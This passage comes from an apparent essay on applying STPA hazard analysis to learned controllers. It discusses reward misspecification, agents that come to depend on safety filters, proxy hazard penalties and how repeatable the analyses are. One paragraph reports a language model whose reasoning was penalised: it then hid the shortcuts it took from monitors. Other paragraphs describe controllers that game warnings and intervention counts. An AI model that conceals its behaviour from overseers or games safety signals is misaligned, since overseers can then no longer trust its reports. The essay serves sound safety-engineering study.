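People would rank the trips in the indifference test, from best to worst, as success, parked, crash. The CARLA reward orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The intersection reward orders all three correctly, so its coefficient is 1, even though it favours driving at a 16% risk of a crash.

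The coefficient can detect this fault if the list includes a gamble, which is possible because the coefficient ranks distributions of trips. For example, the intersection reward gives a crossing with a 10% chance of a crash an expected return of −0.29. That is above the −1 for staying parked, but most people would surely rank it below. One of the six pairs is then in the wrong order, and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

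The coefficient alone doesn't show which pairs are wrong. An objective that ordered 99 pairs correctly but favoured hitting a pedestrian in the hundredth would still score 0.98. STPA links each UCA to its losses, so a team could use those links to choose pairs that the objective must order correctly, whatever its overall score.

The coefficient also doesn't make reward design easy. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it with people designing rewards by hand and found that it could help, but participants still revised their designs 40 times. The same paper adapts the coefficient into a training target for learning a reward from human rankings, some of which an STPA team could supply too.

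STPA does not set an acceptable level of risk. One way to set it is to value every outcome in money, an approach that Knox and colleagues consider promising. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a trip is worth $10 more than staying parked and a crash would kill one person, the trip breaks even at a crash risk of about one in 1.2 million. A real calculation would also need to include injuries, damage and the other losses on the STPA list, and stakeholders may well refuse to price some of them.

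A team could instead keep the losses out of the reward and train the agent under fixed safety constraints. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty to specifying the constraints. Their objection is fair when a developer writes the constraints from memory, but weaker when they come from an STPA, which exists largely to produce them. A distance limit or a crash count is still a proxy, however, and needs the same checks.

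The drone study by Senczyszyn and colleagues comes closest to combining STPA with direct tests of an objective. They added a reward penalty after their tests, but did not report calculating which flights the old or new reward ranked higher. Their operating requirements included a separation limit from the start, so they could have compared the scores of a close pass and a wide one before training.

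Information can also pass from training back to the STPA. After an agent learns to block the ramp, an analyst can add an entry that nobody had thought of:

> The driving policy provides a stop command on the ramp while cars are waiting behind it and there is a safe gap on the highway. [Hazard: vehicles cannot reach their destinations]

The analyst can then look for the same fault elsewhere, such as at a junction or in a car park, where average speed might also reward a car for holding others back. The developer can score those cases before training the next version.

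## What happens when training adapts to the safeguards?

An STPA usually ends in requirements for constraints, monitors and extra feedback. A controller with written rules keeps the same rules when engineers add these safeguards, but a learned controller's behaviour may change, because developers often retrain it with the safeguards in place and training favours whatever scores best in those conditions. The retrained controller may depend on a safety filter, lower a hazard score without lowering the hazard, or make a supervisor's feedback less informative.

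### Relying on a safety filter

A safety filter is a form of run-time assurance that corrects unsafe commands before they reach the machine. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents trained with a filter come to depend on it. The team trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, using 10 random seeds for each of 88 configurations. Some agents trained without a filter, some with one, and some with a filter and a penalty whenever it intervened. The team then ran each trained agent 100 times, both with and without the filter.

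The study found that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Agents trained with one type of filter to dock in two dimensions succeeded in 92% of attempts with it and 34% without it. Penalizing interventions during training narrowed the gap to 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%). Results also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed, so one agent's independence doesn't guarantee that the next will be independent.

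Similar success rates with and without a filter can hide agents' dependence on it. With another type of filter, agents docked successfully in 85% of attempts when it was on and 83% when it was off. But with the filter off, they broke a speed limit at about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt, while agents trained with a penalty for interventions broke it about once per attempt.

Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke the speed limits at about half of their steps, so the filter did not cause the speeding. The reward function rewarded approaching and docking but had no term for speed before the final approach. Because the filter enforced the limits during training, a developer who watched only the filtered runs could have missed this gap in the objective.

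Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found a sharper drop with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. They penalized the agent according to the size of each correction and varied the weight on that penalty. The best possible score for following the path was 250:

| Weight on the correction penalty | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
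|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A developer who compared only the scores with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, which beats a weight of 10 by 3.4 points. Without the filter, that choice scores 31 instead of 211. Agents trained with heavier penalties also broke fewer safety limits without the filter, but every version still broke some. An agent can therefore keep its score without the filter and still be unsafe.

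### Why a filter hides mistakes

A safety filter can remove the evidence an agent needs to learn safe behaviour. Suppose a robot may approach a wall at no more than 2 metres per second. If the agent commands a speed of 10, the filter reduces it to 2. The robot then moves the same way and earns the same reward as if the agent had commanded 2, so training does not favour the safe command.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, point out that a filter also keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the agent gets no practice at escaping them. They trained teams of three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles. With a standard training method, the robots collided in 98.3% of test runs once the researchers removed the filter, although they all reached their goals.

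Two changes solved this in the training scenes. Learning only from the corrected commands reduced the collision rate to 8%. The team also trained the agent to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states, and the collisions stopped. In crowds of 16 robots, which the agent had not trained for, 7% of runs still had a collision.

In STPA terms, the controlled process during training is the machine together with its filter. Without the filter, the controller acts on a different process, and any process model it learned in training is wrong.

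### If the filter always stays on

A policy's reliance on the filter would do little harm if the filter always worked. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe command and allows every safe one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind such a filter can earn as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the limits, provided the same filter stays on after training.

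Some newer designs keep the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety terms out of the task reward, so the policy does not have to trade safety against performance.

This is a good argument for keeping the filter on, but it doesn't make the controller and the filter two independent layers of protection. Suppose the filter is down for one hour in every 1,000. If the controller proposes one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, about one gets through every million hours. If the controller has come to rely on the filter and proposes one every hour, the rate rises to about one every 1,000 hours.

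Bowers and Thomas, for example, listed both training in simulation and command limiters as safeguards for the XQ-58A. If the agents trained with the limiters on, the limiters may have made the training a weaker safeguard.

The proof by Oh and colleagues also concerns reward, so it gives no protection against a misspecified objective where the filter sets no limit. The reward formula for the learned brake of Chae and colleagues, for example, penalizes gentle stops more than hard ones. Without a filter, the risk of hitting the pedestrian gives the agent some reason to brake early. With a filter that always stops the car in time, that risk disappears, and the agent can score well by leaving the braking to the filter. The pedestrian is safer, but the filter makes the existing fault in the reward more dangerous for the driver behind, who faces a hard stop every time.

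### Turning a hazard measure into a reward

Penalizing a safeguard's interventions can reduce reliance on it, but the penalty adds a new proxy objective. Gadipudi and colleagues tested a method that combines this penalty with a second one for approaching a safety limit. With three robots and four obstacles, the two penalties cut the collision rate from 98.3% to 44%. However, the share of robots that reached their goals fell from 100% to 11.4%, a drop that an analyst who tracked only collisions would miss. The researchers explain that every route through a crowded crossing comes close to some limit, so the second penalty discourages all of them.

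A penalty can also fall without the danger falling. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a separation penalty to their drone's reward. Suppose it were calculated at every time step with their laser-based test formula. A drone flying at half the minimum distance from a tree would lose 2.5 points per step. If it spent ten steps at that distance, it would lose 25 points, but a drone passing at twice the speed would lose only 12.5. The faster drone would be just as close to the tree, and a collision would do more damage.

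Training can also exploit sensor errors. Suppose one path passes 0.3 metres from the nearest branch, and the laser measures this correctly. A shorter path passes only 0.1 metres away, but the laser shines through a gap in the twigs and returns 0.6 metres. Both readings are above the 0.25-metre minimum, so neither path incurs a penalty. If the reward favours short flights, training will favour the shorter, more dangerous path.

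These constructed examples show why it helps to keep one measure of the hazard out of training. Training favours any error that raises the score, but creates no such pressure to exploit errors in a measure it never uses. In a simulator, the developer could train on the laser reading and test on the true distance to the tree. The test would show whether the penalty had improved without the true distance improving.

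Adding the true distance to the reward would fix the path through the twigs, but the developer would then need a new independent check, such as measuring clearance with external cameras during real flights. Even a measure outside the reward becomes less independent if the developer uses it to choose between versions. A developer who trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the best test result will tend to pick one that benefited from measurement errors.

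### Feedback that training can change

Supervisors of learned controllers rely on signals such as alarms, confidence scores and counts of filter interventions. Training can change what those signals reveal.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. A supervisor who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the model was behaving better. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

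Something similar could happen in a car. Suppose a learned brake warns the driver whenever it estimates a collision risk above 1%, and the developer penalizes warnings because drivers find them annoying. Training could reduce the warnings by keeping the car further from other traffic, or simply by lowering the risk estimates. If the same estimates control the brakes, lowering them would also delay braking.

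An STPA analyst could classify the silent warning as missing feedback, but would find nothing wrong with the sensors, wiring or display. The analyst would find the cause only by asking whether the controller could score better by changing the signal.

Counts of filter interventions have the same weakness. If training penalizes interventions and the count falls, the controller may have become safer, or it may have learned to stay just inside the filter's threshold, even where that threshold is wrong.

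### Repeating the analysis after retraining

A defender of STPA could reply that a new controller needs a new analysis. Rismani and colleagues describe the steps of STPA as repeating throughout the life of a technology. Their PHASE guideline treats uncertainty about an AI system's capabilities as a reason to adapt the method, and they list ongoing monitoring for new hazards among its benefits. In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues return to the mission phases after each countermeasure and redefine the UCAs and loss scenarios, until the remaining risk is acceptable for the mission.

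This is a fair reply, but a repeat analysis could easily produce the same results as the first. Retraining may leave every box and arrow in an operational control structure unchanged. To notice the effects of training, the analyst has to ask what the developer did and run tests that match:

| Possible change | What to ask about training | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The controller relies on the filter | Was the filter on, and was it the version now in use? | How often the controller breaks each limit in simulation with the filter off |
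| A hazard score has come apart from the hazard | Which measures affected the reward or the choice of version? | A measure of the same hazard that affected neither |
| Feedback has become less informative | Which of the supervisor's signals could affect the score? | Whether the signal matches events that someone has checked another way |

When a filter enforces several limits, switching off the whole filter may not reveal every limit the agent relies on. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes training behind a filter that covers collisions, speed, temperature and battery charge, among other things. An agent could rely on the filter for all of these, but a test without it might end in a collision long before the battery ran low. The analyst would need to switch off one limit at a time.

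The repeat should also revisit old loss scenarios whose severity may have changed. In the analysis by Hobbs and colleagues, a crew member switches off the wingman's filter and turns it back on too late. If the controller rarely needs correcting, the safety pilot may have plenty of time to notice. If it needs correcting every few seconds, the same mistake is much more dangerous. An analyst could write:

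> The developer releases a controller that needs frequent corrections when the crew can switch off the filter in flight. [Hazard: too close to another aircraft]

A requirement might limit how often the filter may intervene. Once the developer trains the controller to meet that limit, the intervention count becomes a target and the analyst needs another check. The team should therefore agree before training which measures the developer may use and which to reserve for the analysis.

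## How complete and repeatable are these analyses?

In small comparisons, STPA has found at least as many hazards as older methods, but each method missed hazards that another found. None of the comparisons was designed to test whether an analyst would notice a bad training objective. There is less evidence on repeatability, and it suggests that two analysts, or one analyst on two occasions, will often produce noticeably different results.

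### Three methods in a classroom

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. FMEA lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects up through the system.

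The participants were 21 engineering and computing students with little experience of safety analysis, in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. For each method, the group had two hours of training, then up to two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

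| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, but each method's average comes from only three group lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this share "recall", which normally means the proportion of everything there was to find. However, the three averages add up to 100%, which would happen if no two methods ever led to the same requirement or, more plausibly, if a requirement found with two methods was counted twice in the total. The figures therefore measure how much each group wrote and can't show how much it missed.

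Some of STPA's lead over FMEA also comes from the extra time its groups spent. The STPA groups listed 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so they listed only about 10% more per hour. They listed about 45% more per hour than the fault tree groups.

The types of requirement came partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Even so, STPA covered only slightly more types than FMEA. The experiment is fairly good evidence that beginners get more from STPA than from fault trees, and weaker evidence that they get more from STPA than from FMEA.

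### Two lists for one brake

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher found 22 hazards with STPA, and another found 21 with FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results.

The STPA and FMEA list similar numbers of hazards, but in the published matching, 11 STPA hazards have no counterpart in the FMEA, and 8 FMEA hazards have none in the STPA.

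Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve unnecessary braking. This fits the method, which requires analysts to ask whether providing each command could be unsafe. The hazards found only with FMEA include an attacker posing as a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. The second of these received the highest risk score in the FMEA, 80 out of a possible 125, so not everything STPA missed was minor.

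The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, and counting each of those pairs as one hazard leaves 19 on the FMEA list. That list includes half of the STPA hazards (11 of 22). If the FMEA analyst also found half of all the hazards in the system, there are about 38 in total. The combined list has 30, so neither analyst found the remaining eight or so.

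This estimate assumes that a hazard one analyst found was no easier than average for the other to find. But some hazards are obvious to everyone, so the true number missed is probably higher. For example, neither list has a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves too little human input, but a driver who presses the pedal during an automatic stop deactivates the collision avoidance. An analyst could reasonably ask what happens if the driver then presses too gently.

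The study arguably did not apply STPA fully. Its table of unsafe commands includes sensor readings, which STPA normally treats as feedback, and gives no context for the entries. A fuller analysis might have found more. The study also had only one analyst per method, so the differences could come from the analysts as much as from the methods.

The same limit applies to *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023). Four analysts each applied a different method to a hypothetical workplace, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark list of risks. The STPA analyst found the largest share of the benchmark risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. Counting false alarms improves on the student experiment, where a long list of poor requirements would have scored well.

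### Practitioners with an hour and a quarter

People in industry have been less enthusiastic. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine participants from the mining industry. The workshops covered driverless haulage, automated underground mining and a remotely controlled processing plant. Participants tried four methods: a general hazard review, a version of FMEA, STPA, and SAfER, which looks at the strategies people might use to respond to a situation.

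Hassall and colleagues conclude that no method was effective alone. SAfER was the most effective overall, and participants found the general review easy to use. STPA was useful for examining gaps in a control system's design in detail.

The schedule probably put STPA at a disadvantage. It came last every day, in a 75-minute mid-afternoon session that covered both the introduction and the analysis. By then the participants had already discussed the same system three times and were probably tired.

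Hassall and colleagues suggest combining parts of the methods. For a new system, a team could draw an STPA-style diagram, use STPA's questions to find unsafe commands, and then rate the impact and likelihood of each command, as in FMEA. The two brake lists support this, since each method found hazards that the other missed. The ratings would also help a team decide what to fix first.

### Comparisons by STPA's own developers

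Some of the most favourable results come from real projects. Sulaman and colleagues describe an STPA of an uncrewed cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. The results included every cause of loss in the fault trees used to certify the spacecraft, as well as others involving software and system design. In an STPA of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, analysts identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

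Leveson and several colleagues also compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended practice for aircraft safety assessment that includes fault trees and FMEA. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, the STPA analysis of an aircraft wheel brake found hazards that the ARP 4761 process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

These results show that STPA can add to professional work, which a classroom experiment cannot show. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had created STPA or helped develop it. A second analysis of almost any kind also tends to add something to a finished one. In a fairer comparison, separate teams would start at the same time, with the same documents and the same number of hours.

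Other comparisons rate the methods without counting the hazards each one misses. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) applied four methods to automatic emergency braking and evaluated them with a framework for studying whether people will accept and use a technology. One of the methods was HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team looks for ways a system could deviate from its design. The ratings help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but they do not measure how many hazards the engineers would overlook.

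Qi and colleagues adapted their comparison of DeepSTPA and standard STPA from that paper. They rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" based on their own judgement, without independent analysts or a list of known hazards to compare against. They also rate DeepSTPA as high in cost and difficulty, and standard STPA as low in both.

The case studies of learned systems rarely compare predicted hazards with later incidents. The comparison would be hard to interpret if no incidents followed, because the developers may have fixed the hazards that the analysts found. An incident that the analysis did not predict would be more informative, because the analysts could trace it to a missing loss, controller or scenario.

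### Where two analysts part ways

STPA gives analysts a fixed procedure but leaves them many choices, such as which losses matter and when to stop looking for causes. In the insulin pump study, for example, where the analysts drew the system boundary determined whether the diagram included anyone who could correct the reward.

Small differences at each step can add up to a large difference in the results. If two teams made the same choice 80% of the time at each of the four steps, and a loss scenario appeared in both analyses only when they agreed at every step, they would share only about 41% of their scenarios (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

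Teams analyzing an AI system can disagree about which losses to list. Nearly everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but Rismani and colleagues note that harms from AI are often disputed and that there is no single agreed idea of an acceptable outcome. One team might list a needless alarm or an unfair score as a loss while another leaves it out. The second team would then have no reason to ask whether the training objective encourages that outcome.

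Direct evidence on STPA is limited. In one test, people applied the method on two occasions, and its reliability and validity were weak to moderate. Two other systems-based methods did about as well.

More detailed evidence exists for CAST, the related method for investigating past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety and human-factors practitioners analysed the Uber crash in Tempe twice, four weeks apart, with CAST and two other methods. The researchers compared each person's two analyses, and compared 10 of the participants with one another. Correlations were only weak to moderate for all three methods, but analysts agreed with one another significantly more when using CAST than when using the other two.

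These participants had an easier task than a real STPA team. The organizers gave them a finished control structure, with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and a list of 17 factors that contributed to the crash. The participants mainly had to assign the factors within that structure. They did not have to decide whether the people who trained the car's classifier belonged in the diagram, or identify a flawed training objective as a possible cause. Real STPA teams have to do both, so they have more room to disagree. But the participants had learned the method that day and had only an hour for each analysis, so experienced analysts might agree more.

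The same paper describes an earlier comparison based on four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causes that different analysts identified overlapped by 65% when they used CAST and by 38% when they used AcciMap, another method for mapping the causes of accidents. The CAST result is respectable, but about a third of the causes still depended on who did the analysis.

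Combining hazard lists from several analysts would catch more hazards, but *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that it would also add more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a training objective, because a developer can often check a suspicion about a reward formula with a few lines of arithmetic. They are harder to accept when each one leads to a new sensor or a flight test.

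### The cost in expert time

A full STPA needs people who know the method and people who know the system. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes an STPA of a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its treatment in real time. Four medical physicists experienced in hazard analysis led the work. They worked with a hospital team, mainly two more physicists and two radiation therapists, and consulted other staff, such as oncologists, when needed.

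Rismani and colleagues put very different amounts of effort into their three case studies:

| System | How the team gathered information |
|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | A preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist, and a published paper on the project |
| Insulin pump | Monthly meetings for eight months with two reinforcement-learning researchers |
| Image generator for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

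The studies adapted the STPA process to the time, data and experts available, which is reasonable but makes their results harder to compare. The insulin study gives the clearest account of a bad reward, perhaps partly because of its eight months of meetings.

Outside traditional safety-critical fields, few developers are likely to spend this much time. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) report in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that earlier researchers found STPA potentially useful for machine learning but too slow for rapid development, and that developers often lacked the expertise. Frequent retraining makes this worse, because if a team updates a controller every week, an eight-month analysis will describe a version long out of date.

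### Handing the work to a language model

Language models could reduce the effort STPA takes. In their survey, Qi and colleagues list their own 2023 case study with ChatGPT as the first to investigate this use. Hong and colleagues later worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the leading ones, on a modified STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

The model helped Hong and colleagues list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged the hazards into 50 while a person supervised. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of many of these, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

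Hong and colleagues then used the model to suggest 10 to 15 safeguards for each of three hazards: poor personalization, a lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. Doing the same for all 50 hazards would produce 500 to 750 suggestions for someone to assess. The model made the list much easier to write, but people still had to decide what mattered. At one minute each, reading the original 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours.

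Some entries are also weak by STPA's own standards. One hazard is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", and one suggested safeguard is to develop one. A hazard should describe a dangerous state, such as a fault that continues for days because nobody notices it. The team could then consider several ways to prevent it, and a dashboard might not be the best.

The later steps were more useful. Hong and colleagues examined what could go wrong when data scientists change the chatbot's model or its instructions. In one loss scenario, the data scientists trust a new version too much and do not check how it works with the trail database. The team also realized their monitoring plan was naive, because nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard or keep looking after too many false alerts. They added automated alerts, a process for reducing false ones, and a monthly check-in with the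 person responsible.

Advocates of the approach ran this demonstration and did not compare the results with an expert's analysis. Current models would probably write better lists. They might also make it easier to study how much the analyst's choices matter, because a team could repeat the analysis with little effort using different losses or a different system boundary. But agreement between repeated runs would be weaker evidence than agreement between people, because one model may overlook the same hazard every time.

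The example also leaves out the training objective. Data scientists in the control structure can change the model's version or its instructions, but nobody in the analysed loop trains the model. This omission is understandable for a small team using another company's model. A team that trains its own controller could give the language model the reward formula or labelling rules along with the list of losses, and ask it for cases where a worse outcome scores higher than a better one.
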